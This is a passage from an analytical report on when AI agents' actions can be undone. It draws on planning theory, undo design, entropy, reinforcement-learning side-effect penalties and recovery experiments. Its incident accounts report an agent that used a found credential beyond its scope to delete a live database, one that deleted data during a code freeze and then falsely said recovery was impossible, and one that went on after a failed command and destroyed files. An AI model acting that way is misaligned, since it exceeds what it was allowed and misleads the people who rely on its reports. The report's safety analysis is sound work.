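Canonaco and colleagues suggest using the cost of undoing an action to decide when an agent should ask a person. The agent could go ahead if that cost has a small guaranteed limit, and ask first if the action is irreversible, only weakly reversible, or has no acceptable limit on the cost. The shopping agent would then fill the cart on its own but might need approval to place the order. This agrees with the approval rules that developers already use, but it also gives a reason why some actions need approval and a number that an operator can adjust.

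They tested their method on 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems, the same collection that Med and colleagues had used. Under the simplest pricing, where every action costs 1, the results were:

| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed undo with a limit on the cost | 383 |
| Guaranteed undo found, but with no limit on the cost | 506 |
| Possible undo, with no guarantee established | 11 |
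| Irreversible from every state | 158 |
| Not classified | 813 |

The 506 are little evidence about actions in general, since 504 of them come from a single air travel problem. The 813 are more interesting because the tests looked for one method of undoing an action that works from every state, or for proof that no state allows an undo, and over two-fifths of the actions met neither standard. Med and colleagues had likewise attributed their many undetermined cases to the requirement that one method work from every state, though they added that their methods can miss some actions that do meet it.

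Of the 1,871 actions, 693 definitely fail because they change a variable that their preconditions leave open, as the sale banner tool does. Different starting states then lead to the same result, so no single policy can guarantee a return to the original one. The actions come from puzzles with complete rules, so the proportions don't carry over to real software. But many actions don't fit an unconditional label even when the rules are complete.

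### Closing a browser tab

The full results of Waghmare and Sufi's closed-tab experiment show the same dependence in ordinary software. They typed drafts into a web form, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. They varied how the page stored the draft, the browser, and whether they reopened the closed tab or opened the page again from its address.

Four versions of the page had a plain text box. One saved nothing, one used session storage (a temporary store that belongs to the tab), one saved every change to the computer, and one saved only the first edit. A fifth version had a rich text editor, which allows formatting, and saved nothing.

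| How the page stored the draft | Address opened afresh, all three browsers | Tab reopened in Chromium or Firefox | Tab reopened in Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box, nothing saved | Lost | Full draft | Lost |
| Plain box, session storage | Lost | Full draft | Lost |
| Plain box, every change saved | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Plain box, first edit saved | First edit only | Full draft | First edit only |
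| Rich editor, nothing saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

A fixed label would work for two of the five rows (the page that saved every change and the unsaved rich editor). In the other three, the result depended on both the browser and the recovery route.

The storage and the browser are part of the situation when the agent closes the tab, but a person or agent chooses the recovery route afterwards. Under the planners' definition, closing a Chromium tab with unsaved plain text is reversible because some sequence of actions brings the text back. But a user who just types the address in again will find an empty box.

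Waghmare and Sufi are careful about how much they claim. They ran Chromium and Firefox without a visible window and controlled them through software, but tested Safari through its ordinary menus. The browsers' settings also differed, so the results don't show that the browser engines caused the differences between browsers. Each result in the table rests on two made-up drafts, each tested twice. The experiment didn't cover crashes, logins or drafts kept on a website's own servers. An empty box shows only that one recovery method failed, and another might have worked. They also didn't sample pages in a way that could show how often people lose drafts in practice.

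Their list of tools rates closing a tab as R3, hard to recover, and they left that label unchanged. The label is cautious, and too strict for a page that saves every change. They say that anyone who wants to treat the action as R1 must first check that a recovery path works under the conditions where the agent will run.

### Labels with conditions

Defenders of labels can reasonably reply that a label can include its conditions. Someone can still write down "Driving from A to B is reversible if C is free" in advance, review it and apply it to every truck. Waghmare and Sufi already use rules that make a tool's class depend on its arguments. They suggest that adding preconditions or more facts about the context could improve their records, but they haven't tested this.

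In planning theory, Chrpa and colleagues show that a planner can divide the states where an action applies into groups, described by conditions φ₁, φ₂, ..., φₙ, and find one reverse plan for each group. If the groups together cover every state where the action applies, the action is universally reversible. The result is in effect a label with *n* entries, each pairing a condition with a reverse plan, and two entries are enough for the sale banner.

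A label can account for many conditions without listing every combination, because many combinations have the same answer. Ten independent yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody would write or review a list that long. The browser table has 30 combinations of storage, browser and route, but two rules identify every case in which the full draft came back: either the page saved every change, or the draft was in a plain text box and someone reopened the tab in Chromium or Firefox.

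Finding out whether a condition holds is often harder than writing it down. A program can check a call's arguments by reading the call, but to learn whether a merge is pending or a parcel has shipped, it has to check the state of the world. That state may change before anyone tries to undo the action. The schema results also show that no program can check every label correctly if the conditions are unrestricted.

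A conditional label saves work only if its conditions are easier to check than reversibility itself. A developer could label every tool "reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state", but that label would be useless, even though it would never be wrong, because the agent would have to solve the whole problem again at each call. "R1 if no merge is pending" is a useful label because the agent can check the condition with a quick look at the folder. The condition in "R1 if the customer has a complete backup that still works" may be no easier to check than reversibility, since the only sure way to check it is to restore the backup.

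## The case that reversibility depends on the observer's model

An agent may delete a record without knowing that the customer has a complete, working backup. The deletion then looks permanent to the agent but temporary to the customer, which suggests that reversibility depends on who is judging.

Two observers may disagree about whether an action is reversible because one tracks variables that the other ignores, so they mean different things by "the same state". In that case reversibility is relative to a description. Or they may agree on what counts as the same state, but one of them doesn't know about some recovery route or effect. If that alone could change whether the action is reversible, reversibility would be relative to knowledge. The Replit agent's false report that nobody could restore the database came from a lack of knowledge, because nobody disagreed about what restoring it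 would mean.

The case for relativity to a description is much the stronger of the two, and it needs only a line of algebra.

### Coarse and fine descriptions

Take a detailed description of the world and a coarser one that merges some of its states. Let *f*(*s*) be the coarse state that contains the detailed state *s*. Suppose someone takes action *a* in *s*, and a sequence of further actions π then leads back to *s*. Then

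π(*a*(*s*)) = *s*, and therefore *f*(π(*a*(*s*))) = *f*(*s*)

So if π returns to the original state in the detailed description, it also does so in the coarse one. The converse does not always hold, because π might end in a different detailed state that belongs to the same coarse state.

In the shopping model of Canonaco and colleagues, the states cover only the status of the purchase, so an agent that has placed an order can get back to a full cart. Suppose the model also counted every order the account has ever placed, and the count stood at 7. Placing the order would raise it to 8, and neither cancelling nor any other action would lower it, so the agent could never return to a state with a count of 7. Placing an order would then be irreversible, although nothing about the shop or the order had changed.

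Real software keeps records of this kind. When Waghmare and Sufi tested whether a soft reset undoes a Git commit, they compared the branch's latest commit, the staged changes, the files and any merge markers. They left out the reflog, Git's list of the commits a branch has pointed to, which grows with each commit and each reset. Every reset would have failed the test if they had included it.

At one extreme, an observer's description of the world's state includes the full history of everything anyone has done. No action is then reversible, because any attempt to undo it only makes the history longer. At the other extreme, the description has only one state, so every action is reversible because the world never leaves that state. An observer who is free to choose the description can therefore classify any action as reversible or irreversible.

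Merging states has a drawback even for someone who wants an action to count as reversible. If a description merges "shipped" and "not shipped" into "ordered", the order can still be undone in either case, but an observer who sees only "ordered" can't tell whether to cancel it or return the goods.

### Undo as an intention

Software designers ran into the problem of history when they tried to define the undo button. In *Reflections on Undo*, Mancini, Dix and Levialdi consider an obvious definition, that a command followed by "undo" should have the same effect as doing nothing. If the rule also covers "undo" itself, pressing the button twice should have no effect either. They prove that no system with more than two states can satisfy the rule for both ordinary commands and "undo" itself.

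Suppose command A would change a document from state *s*₀ to *s*_A, and command B would change it from *s*₀ to *s*_B. From either new state, "undo" leads back to *s*₀. A second "undo" has to cancel the first, so it must lead to *s*_A if the user came from *s*_A and to *s*_B if the user came from *s*_B. But the system is in *s*₀ in both cases, and the same command in the same state can have only one result. So *s*_A and *s*_B must be the same state, and since A and B could be any commands, all commands must do the same thing in *s*₀.

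Many people object that they use a program that works this way. In Word 5, for example, pressing "undo" twice brought the change back. Mancini and colleagues answer that "state" can mean either the contents of the document or the complete state of the program, including its undo records. After a command and an "undo", the document is as it was but the records are different, and Word could reverse the undo only because of that difference.

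In a shared document, it is also unclear whose change the undo button should reverse. Suppose one person changes a title, a colleague corrects a typo elsewhere, and the first person then presses "undo". The colleague's correction is the most recent change, but the first person almost certainly wants the old title back. Abowd and Dix (1992), in *Giving undo attention*, studied shared editors and came to regard undo as a user's intention that the system should support, whereas earlier work had treated it as a command to implement. Mancini and colleagues describe undo as the intention to recover a past situation, which the user can carry out with any function of the system, for example by retyping the old title.

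On this account, a person's purpose determines what counts as undoing an action. Undoing an order might mean getting the money back to one shopper and removing the order from the purchase history to another. The approach doesn't settle every conflict between users. Dix writes in *Undo and History* that the formal analysis of undo for several users confirmed that "some nasty cases will always remain".

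### Mixing two kinds of argon

Entropy in physics is a close parallel. It never falls in an isolated system, so a process that raises it there is irreversible. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, E. T. Jaynes (1965) stressed that entropy is "anthropomorphic", meaning that it depends partly on how people choose to describe and handle a system.

He developed the point in *The Gibbs Paradox*, where he credits J. Willard Gibbs with the correct analysis in 1875. Suppose a box has a partition down the middle and *N* molecules of gas on each side, at the same temperature and pressure. If the two gases are different, removing the partition lets them mix, and the entropy rises by 2*Nk* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Separating them again takes work equal to at least the temperature times that increase.

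If both sides contain the same gas, the molecules mingle just as thoroughly but the entropy doesn't rise. When someone slides the partition back in, each side has the same temperature, pressure and quantity of gas as before. The molecules don't need to be back where they started, because a description in those terms doesn't include which molecule is where.

Suppose there are two kinds of argon that nobody can tell apart, so mixing them changes nothing for any chemist. Then somebody discovers a solvent, which Jaynes calls whifnium, that dissolves only one kind. A chemist with whifnium can extract work from the mixing and must do work to reverse it, so her calculation includes a rise in entropy that earlier chemists' calculations didn't. Both calculations are right for the variables they use. She could also produce effects that would look to chemists without whifnium like violations of the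 second law of thermodynamics. McGlynn (2025) says that the paradox still causes problems for students and teachers, and that Jaynes dealt with it in a logically consistent way.

Like the order counter, the second kind of argon makes an otherwise reversible process irreversible. The parallel is limited because physicists call a process reversible only if the surroundings can also return to their earlier state. The chemist can separate the argon, but doing so uses up work. People who ask whether an agent can undo something usually accept that undoing it may take a little effort.

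Jaynes's argument does not support the idea that ignorance makes a process reversible. The earlier chemists were right, given the variables they had chosen. But a chemist who thinks both sides contain argon when one contains neon, and whose own instruments could show the difference, is wrong about whether the mixing is reversible.

### Unknown routes and unknown effects

An undo feature helps only if the user knows there has been a mistake and the mistake "can in fact be undone" (Thimbleby, 1991). Either condition can hold without the other.

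The direction of an observer's error about reversibility depends on what their model leaves out. If the model lacks an action, such as restoring a backup, the observer may miss a way back and will tend to think too many actions are irreversible. Learning about another action can add ways back but can't remove any. If the model lacks a variable, the observer may overlook an effect that matters and count something as a way back even though it leaves that effect in place.

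An agent that is too pessimistic about what it can undo asks for needless approvals, or gives up on data that it could have recovered. Too much optimism is usually worse, because the agent goes ahead with actions it cannot undo. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) argue in *Alas I am Undone* that human users likewise take more risks and make more mistakes when they trust an undo button, and that some of those mistakes may be permanent where programs implement undo inconsistently.

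### Learning what is reversible

A program can also try to learn from experience which actions it can undo. Most of this research concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted such a program to avoid needless damage, like breaking a vase while crossing a room, without anyone having to list every object it should leave alone.

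Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward. The simplest penalty depends on whether the program can still return to an earlier state, but that penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability measures how many states the program has put out of reach:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *b* is a baseline state to compare it with, and |*S*| is the number of states. The sum runs over every state *x*. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the program can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't. Two vases, each intact or broken, give four states. With both intact, the program can reach all four. After it breaks one vase it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4, and after it breaks both the penalty is 3/4.

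One test puzzle shows why the degree of irreversibility matters. The program has to push a box out of its way, either to the right or into a corner, where it will stay for good. If it pushes the box right, it can push it back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box. Both moves are therefore strictly irreversible, and a program with the simple penalty took the shorter path and pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it took the longer, safer path, because pushing the box right ruled out far fewer states.

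The baseline matters too, because the world changes even without the program. In another puzzle, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline for relative reachability, the program took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. They prefer to compare against the state that would have followed if the program had done nothing at its last step.

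Relative reachability depends on the observer's model in two ways. Its penalty is an average over only the states in the agent's description of the world, so a description that omits vases gives no penalty for breaking them. The agent also has to estimate which states it can reach from the moves it has made so far. It starts by assuming that it can't get from any state to any other, so it counts a change as permanent until its past moves include a way back. Even in this form, the exact calculation is feasible only for very small worlds.

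In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues avoid comparing every pair of states. They take two moments from a record of the program's experience, shuffle them, and train a neural network to judge which came first. *Learning the Arrow of Time* explored a related idea in 2019.

*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) explains the method with a glass and a rubber ball. When a glass falls off a table and shatters, the intact glass always comes before the pieces, so the network can order the two moments with confidence. A ball bounces back up, so "ball on the table" comes before "ball on the floor" only about half the time. A score near 1 suggests an irreversible change, and a score near 0.5 suggests a reversible one. The network compares only moments fairly close together, and the researchers choose the score above which a move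 counts as irreversible.

This worked well in simple games. In one, the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 50,000 steps. A program that chose moves at random lasted all 50,000 when a filter rejected the moves that the network rated irreversible, while standard learning programs typically lasted fewer than 3,000. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, about 1% of moves are irreversible. A program penalized for such moves got stuck less often but still solved almost every level, including the half or so that require at least one irreversible push.

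However, the score is based on what has happened, so it can miss reversals that are possible but never occur. *Learning to Undo* (2025) defines the score relative to a fixed policy and a fixed length of run. If an agent never cancels orders, "no order" will always come before "order placed" in its experience, and the network will rate ordering as irreversible even at a shop where cancelling is easy. The network could also use a clock on the screen to put every pair of moments in order, so everything would look irreversible, just as it does when the state includes the full history.

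Later researchers used different evidence of reversibility. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a program that requests labels, trains a reversibility classifier on them, and uses the classifier to check whether the program is already in an irreversible state. *Learning to Undo* estimates reversibility from how often the program returns to an earlier state within a set number of steps. The problem remains open. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) compared several methods for learning safely or without outside resets, including the rollback mechanism from *Learning to Undo*. As the tasks became less reversible, all of these methods fell into irreversible traps more often, while programs that somebody reset after each attempt kept learning. On tasks with the same layout but no irreversible moves, none of the reset-free methods got trapped.

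### The realist reply

The realist's answer to relativity to knowledge is that once the description, the principal and the available means are fixed, a way back either exists or doesn't, regardless of how a program rates the action. In the shopping model, no route from a shipped order back to a full cart costs less than 12. An agent that believes in a route costing 5 is wrong, and it would be odd to say that the order is reversible at a cost of 5 "for that agent".

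Suppose an agent deletes a folder on Monday, everyone believes it is gone, and on Friday an administrator finds a forgotten backup. It makes more sense to say that the deletion was reversible all week and everyone was mistaken until Friday than to say that the discovery made an irreversible deletion reversible, as we would have to if reversibility depended on knowledge. Waghmare and Sufi take this view when they argue that claims about recovery "should be falsifiable". They want each claim to specify the affected state, the principal's authority, the saved information, the recovery action and the conditions under which it works, so that someone can test it and find it wrong.

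The realist must concede that reversing an action sometimes requires knowledge. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a novel. Nobody would call the deletion reversible, because without the text nobody knows which keys to press. Yet some sequence of keystrokes would reproduce the novel, and the agent is able to press every key. Reversibility must therefore require more than the existence of a sequence of actions that leads back. The deletion is irreversible under the planners' idea of uniform reversibility, which requires one plan that works whatever the earlier state was, because no fixed series of keystrokes restores every possible novel. It is also irreversible under Waghmare and Sufi's requirement for a record of the earlier state.

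The realist can concede this and keep nearly all of their position. Having the information helps to make an action reversible, but whether a principal has it, or could look it up, is itself a fact that the principal can be wrong about. An administrator may be sure that last night's backup ran when it didn't, and that belief doesn't make an action any more reversible.

The claim that reversibility depends on what the observer knows is therefore mostly a claim about evidence. An agent can act only on what it believes, and when it has no evidence that an action can be undone, it should usually ask first, out of caution about a fact it doesn't know. The realist reply doesn't refute the claim that reversibility depends on a description, because the realist needs somebody to fix the description before there is a fact about whether the action is reversible.

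### Choosing what to track

The choice of description can determine whether an action counts as reversible, so it matters who chooses the description and when. A company whose agent has failed to undo an action could keep dropping variables from the description until the undo counted as successful. Setting the effect boundary before the action, as Waghmare and Sufi did before their tests, prevents this but doesn't show which boundary is best.

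A description can reasonably ignore the difference between two states if it doesn't matter to anyone the action affects. Most shoppers don't care whether their account shows seven past orders or eight, so a description can leave out the counter. But if a shop closes the accounts of people who cancel too often, a record of cancelled orders affects what the shopper can do next, so a good description includes it. Krakovna and colleagues similarly propose giving each state a weight, which a program could learn from human feedback, because people value being able to reach some states much more than others. They also define a version of reachability that gives credit for reaching a similar state, which would suit a shopper who is happy with another shirt of the same kind.

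This standard is more demanding than the one in Jaynes's example. His chemists can leave out a variable that none of them can measure or control. An agent's tools may not show the half hour that a packer wasted on a cancelled order, but the packer still lost it. An agent that tracked only what its tools report would judge most of its actions easy to undo.

The people affected may also want different things. The shopper may want every trace of the order gone, while the shop's accountant needs a record that it existed. People who label tools can likewise disagree if one counts an effect that another ignores. Like the chemists before whifnium, people can't always tell what will matter later. An order history that nobody reads this year might affect a credit decision next year.

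Some descriptions are still better than others. For the user whose refund arrived after the rent was due, a description that omits the missed rent is worse than one that omits the order counter. But several defensible descriptions may remain, and the same action can be reversible under one and irreversible under another. A cautious operator could count an action as reversible only if a single recovery route satisfies everyone affected, but very few actions would pass that test if there were enough people who each cared about something different.

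## Deleted data and the things that depend on it

Data is more likely to be restored exactly than anything else an agent can destroy, because a copy of a record is as good as the original. But other records, programs and people rely on data, and they carry on while it is missing. A deletion could therefore be called undone when the records are restored, or only when the problems caused by their absence have also been fixed.

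### PocketOS loses its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its database on a volume (rented storage space) at Railway, a cloud hosting company. An AI agent deleted the volume on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

The company's founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test version of the system when it hit a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. In an unrelated file it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web addresses. The token also worked for every other command in Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway instructions. The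 agent sent a single command, volumeDelete, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane blamed Railway for keeping them on the same volume as the data, and the newest copy he could use was three months old. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer, so he restored the old copy. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

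Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered. Both Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch. That excludes the wait beforehand, which lasted most of the weekend.

According to Railway engineer Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site for every customer, including those who never set up their own. The agent's command had also deleted things linked to the volume, which made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website.

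Railway probably recovered all or nearly all of the data, though reports differ. Techzine wrote that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered, while PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that Railway found "a more recent backup". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) calls the recovery apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data. Techzine's version follows Crane's first post and doesn't mention Railway's recovery, so it probably describes the situation on Saturday. The other three accounts are compatible if the disaster backup was recent. None of them gives the time of that backup, which would lack any booking made between then and the deletion.

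### The same deletion with and without an undo

At the time, a Railway customer who deleted a volume through the dashboard, the company's website for managing an account, had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program that deleted one through the API had no such period.

Another customer had learned this eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) admitted deleting the wrong volume through the API and asked whether Railway had any copy, even one from its own infrastructure. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. If Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone, it may have had a copy of that database too, but the employee didn't mention looking for one.

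A single label for the action "delete a volume" would have been wrong for either the dashboard or the API. A narrower label for volumeDelete could have been "irreversible", which is in effect how Railway's documentation described it. That label would have been accurate for Crane, who could not undo the deletion, but not for Railway, which could. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) still describes the old command as having "no recovery path". Railway had just recovered a volume deleted that way, so the description makes sense only if it refers to what the customer can do.

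The "irreversible" label would have been a good reason to ask for approval. But it would have had to apply to the command itself, because the agent sent the request with curl, a general-purpose program for contacting web services, rather than with a tool made for deleting volumes.

Railway then gave deletions through the API the same 48-hour delay as deletions through the dashboard. The command kept its name, but anyone who had labelled it irreversible in March would have had to relabel it in May. Abdelwahab's simplified version of the delayed-deletion code calculates a deletion time and marks the volume to be deleted then, so a customer who changes their mind cancels a deletion that hasn't happened yet. Gray's database systems postponed real actions for much the same reason, and here too the action is final once it happens. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody notices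 until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed and the customer is too late to cancel.

The delay can also make a successful deletion look like a failure. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user meirelon reported a fault to Railway and kept repeating the delete command because the deleted volumes still appeared in the list. The deletions had worked, but the volumes were still in their 48-hour period. An agent that checks its work by listing the volumes could easily make the same mistake.

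The PocketOS case fits the situation view well. Whether anyone could recover the data depended on which interface the agent had used, whether a copy existed elsewhere, and whether someone at Railway with access to that copy was willing to help. None of these facts can be inferred just from knowing that the agent deleted a volume.

The case also shows that people's beliefs are a poor guide to whether a deletion is permanent. Crane thought the recent data was probably lost, and the agent called deleting a volume the most "irreversible action possible" when he asked it to explain itself. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, a security executive also calls the deletion irreversible, although the article reports the recovery. If they meant that nobody could get the data back, they were wrong, since the disaster backup existed all weekend. The executive might reasonably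 have meant something broader. A rental company that turned away customers on Saturday could not go back and serve them that day, so the deletion remains irreversible if we count lost business among its effects.

### Replit's agent gives the wrong answer

Nine months earlier, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. In posts that LatestLY reprinted, Lemkin wrote that the agent told him it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases. He tried the feature anyway, and it worked.

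The correct answer, that a rollback covers database changes as well as code edits, was in a passage of Replit's documentation quoted by The Stack. A company spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" and that Replit had since made it search the documentation. According to Fortune (2025), Replit also began automatically separating test databases from live ones and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan.

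After the data was recovered, California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* still repeated the agent's error, stating that Lemkin couldn't roll back the changes. It then reported that Replit's chief executive said the company had backups.

Labeling every database deletion "irreversible" would have repeated the agent's mistake, though the label would be correct on a service that keeps no copies. On the situation view, this deletion was reversible because Replit had saved checkpoints. It also mattered who could undo the deletion, since Lemkin could start the rollback himself, while Crane had to wait for someone at Railway.

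Replit is a weaker case than PocketOS for the view that reversibility depends on the observer's model, because the Replit agent was simply wrong about a fact. Its mistake could still have done lasting damage. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand while a good copy sat unused.

The opposite mistake can destroy data. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's programming agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and tried to move each file there, which deleted the files one after another. When the user asked for them back, there was no folder to move them back from. Moving a file is reversible only if the destination exists, even though it sounds like a safely reversible action.

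### Later work

Replit's rollback affects the user's whole development environment, according to the documentation The Stack quoted. Even a successful rollback to recover a table could therefore lose the user an hour of good programming done since the checkpoint. Waghmare and Sufi tested what different recovery methods do to such later work in files and databases.

The file experiment tested three recovery methods in four situations on each of four versions of a text file, for a total of 48 observations. The versions differed only in their character sets and line endings. The simplest method replaced the whole file with a snapshot, a copy saved before the agent's edit. A more cautious method did this only if nobody had changed the file since the edit.

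The last method was a three-way merge, which compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it, and the current file. A program can find the agent's changes by comparing the first two versions, and other people's later changes by comparing the last two. If the changes don't overlap, the program can remove the agent's and keep everyone else's.

| Situation | Whole snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
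|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file afterwards | Original file restored | Original file restored | Original file restored |
| Someone edits a separate paragraph | Later work erased | Nothing restored, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later work erased | Nothing restored, later work kept | Nothing restored, later work kept |
| No copy can be saved first | Edit not made | Edit not made | Edit not made |

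The result in each cell was the same for all four versions of the file. Restoring the whole snapshot therefore erased later work in all eight observations that had any. In cells marked "nothing restored", the method deferred the decision and left the agent's mistake in the file. That protects a colleague's work, but somebody still has to fix the mistake.

Waghmare and Sufi also ran six tools for Git and for SQLite, a small database program, through 16 situations with two sets of text in each. Some recoveries failed even when nobody else was involved. The soft reset lost Git's merge markers, and the usual rollback could not undo a database update because the database had already committed the change by the time the tool returned.

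In another Git test, an attempt to undo the agent's commit removed a colleague's commit from the branch instead. The colleague had made a commit after the agent's, and the experimenters then told Git to step back by one commit. The agent's commit stayed in place, and the colleague's file survived on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented the error.

The experimenters created a database table, as an agent might, and then added a row to it on behalf of someone else. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but also destroyed the new row. A test that compared only the database's state before the table was created with its state after the table was deleted would have recorded a perfect recovery.

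A more selective method did better with ordinary updates. The experimenters saved the old value of a row before changing it. To undo the change, they told the database to put the old value back only if the row still held the value that the agent had written. The results for these recoveries show how different the two aims are:

| Recovery after someone else's change | Database or branch back to its starting state | Later work kept |
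|---|---|---|
| Delete the agent's table after someone adds a row | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Reverse the agent's update after someone changes a different row | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Step back one commit after a colleague commits | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

These were small, artificial trials designed to test particular claims about recovery, so the counts don't indicate how often such losses happen. The later changes were also finished before each recovery began, so Waghmare and Sufi did not test what happens when somebody changes a file between the check and the restoration, as might happen on a busy system. But one clear failure refutes a claim that a method is always safe, and restoring a whole snapshot fails if a colleague has added even one sentence since it was taken.

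### Going back and taking out one change

Let *s* be the state before the agent acts, *a* the agent's action, and *w* the work that other people do afterwards. The current state is then *w*(*a*(*s*)). Someone who restores a snapshot is trying to return to *s*, while someone who wants to remove only the agent's effect is trying to reach *w*(*s*), the state that would exist if the others had done their work and the agent had done nothing. These states are the same only if the later work would have left *s* unchanged.

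The planners' definition of reversibility, π(*a*(*s*)) = *s*, covers only the first aim. It omits *w* because the reverse plan starts from the state the action produced. This assumption is reasonable for a single-player puzzle, but not for a database that a hundred people use.

An exact inverse of the agent's action can still achieve the second aim if it doesn't matter whether the inverse comes before or after the later work. In that case

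*a*⁻¹(*w*(*a*(*s*))) = *w*(*a*⁻¹(*a*(*s*))) = *w*(*s*)

Edits to separate paragraphs meet this condition, but edits to the same line don't, which is why the merge deferred. The row in the agent's table is a harder case because *w*(*s*) doesn't exist. Without the table, there is nowhere to put the row. No recovery program can calculate the right answer, so someone has to decide whether to keep the table, move the row elsewhere or lose the row.

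PocketOS faced the same problem on a larger scale. By Sunday the rental companies had been working for a day or more from the three-month-old copy and their reconstructed bookings. Restoring Friday's database would have erased anything they had entered since, while keeping the weekend's version would have left them without three months of records. PocketOS needed to combine the two, and Abdelwahab's post doesn't explain how anyone did this.

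### Hidden dependencies

A three-way merge can detect that two edits are in different places, but not that one depends on the other. Suppose an agent wrongly raises a car's daily rate from $40 to $60, and a colleague then writes a three-day quote of $180 in another paragraph. Using the merge to undo the agent's edit restores the $40 rate but keeps the $180 quote, which is now wrong.

Dependencies between systems are harder to see. Some are links between records. After Crane restored the old copy, his newest customers had no account in his database, but the payments company Stripe was still billing them. He expected the mismatch to take weeks to sort out. Railway later returned the missing accounts, so in this case recovering the data presumably also repaired much of what depended on it.

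Other dependencies don't repair themselves. A cache is a temporary copy of data that helps a program respond faster. If a booking site's cache is updated while the database is empty, the site may go on showing every car as free after the bookings return. A nightly program that closes the accounts of customers with no bookings might also run while the bookings are missing, and restoring them doesn't reopen those accounts. Restoring a database can also make a job run twice. If the backup lacks the record that Friday's invoices were sent, the program that sends them may do so again.

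Restoring deleted data does not undo decisions people made while it was missing. A clerk at a van rental company who cannot see any bookings may give the last van to the first customer who arrives, even though someone else has reserved it. When the bookings are restored, that reservation will be for a van that has already gone.

Checking whether a deletion has been undone is more useful if it covers both the records and the dependent things that somebody can still correct, such as accounts, invoices and caches. By that test, the deletion at PocketOS was undone only when the billing was right too, and the lost Saturday is a harm that calls for compensation. Engineers have good reason to check only whether the records have returned, because that is easy to test and the records are their responsibility, but this narrower test would count a restoration as a success even if it billed every customer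 twice. A stricter test, which requires everything affected to be as it would have been without the deletion, would fail for almost any deletion that someone noticed, since noticing it already took time.

### What an operator can find out beforehand

An operator can learn a lot before giving an agent access. Crane could have tested whether his token worked for more than web addresses. By his own account, Railway's documentation included a warning that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Many databases keep a list of the links between their tables, and the company's scheduled jobs are usually listed somewhere. The surest test of a backup is to restore it to a spare machine and see whether the software runs.

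Operators can also prepare for mistakes they can't foresee. A consultant told IT Brew that a cleaning company's agent might overwrite good records, so he added a temporary holding area for new records where an employee can catch errors before they spread. In the same article, a technology specialist at the accounting firm PwC recommends having an ordinary script make critical changes and save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact reverse operation. Vanlightly suggests keeping the means of recovery outside the agent's control, because an agent that has misunderstood the situation may make it worse when trying to fix it.

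These precautions cover only the systems an operator knows about. The operator may not know about a spreadsheet that a customer fills from the database every morning, or a program at another company that reacts when a record disappears. Waghmare and Sufi say their tests don't show that "hidden downstream automation" can be classified reliably. Even a supplier's emergency backups can be invisible to outsiders, as they were to Crane.

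Nobody can list the later work in advance, but an operator can control how long it accumulates. Crane noticed the deletion and contacted Railway within ten minutes. If Railway had restored the volume then, there would have been few new bookings to merge and no Saturday queue at the rental desks.

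## Sent messages and disclosed information

Restoring a database returns missing data to its owner. Withdrawing a message is harder because someone else may already have its contents. Suppose a company's agent emails a supplier a setup guide that includes the password to the company's customer database. The supplier now has a copy of the guide, and people outside the company may know the password, which would let them log in and take the customers' details.

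After a password is emailed to a supplier, the company can undo some of the effects without undoing the others. If the supplier reads the email and then deletes it, the copy is gone, but the supplier still knows what it said. Changing the password protects the company again, even if the email is still in the supplier's inbox. Exclusive knowledge is the hardest to recover, because the company can't make a reader forget the message and often can't find out whether anyone read it.

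### Undo send, recall and "delete for everyone"

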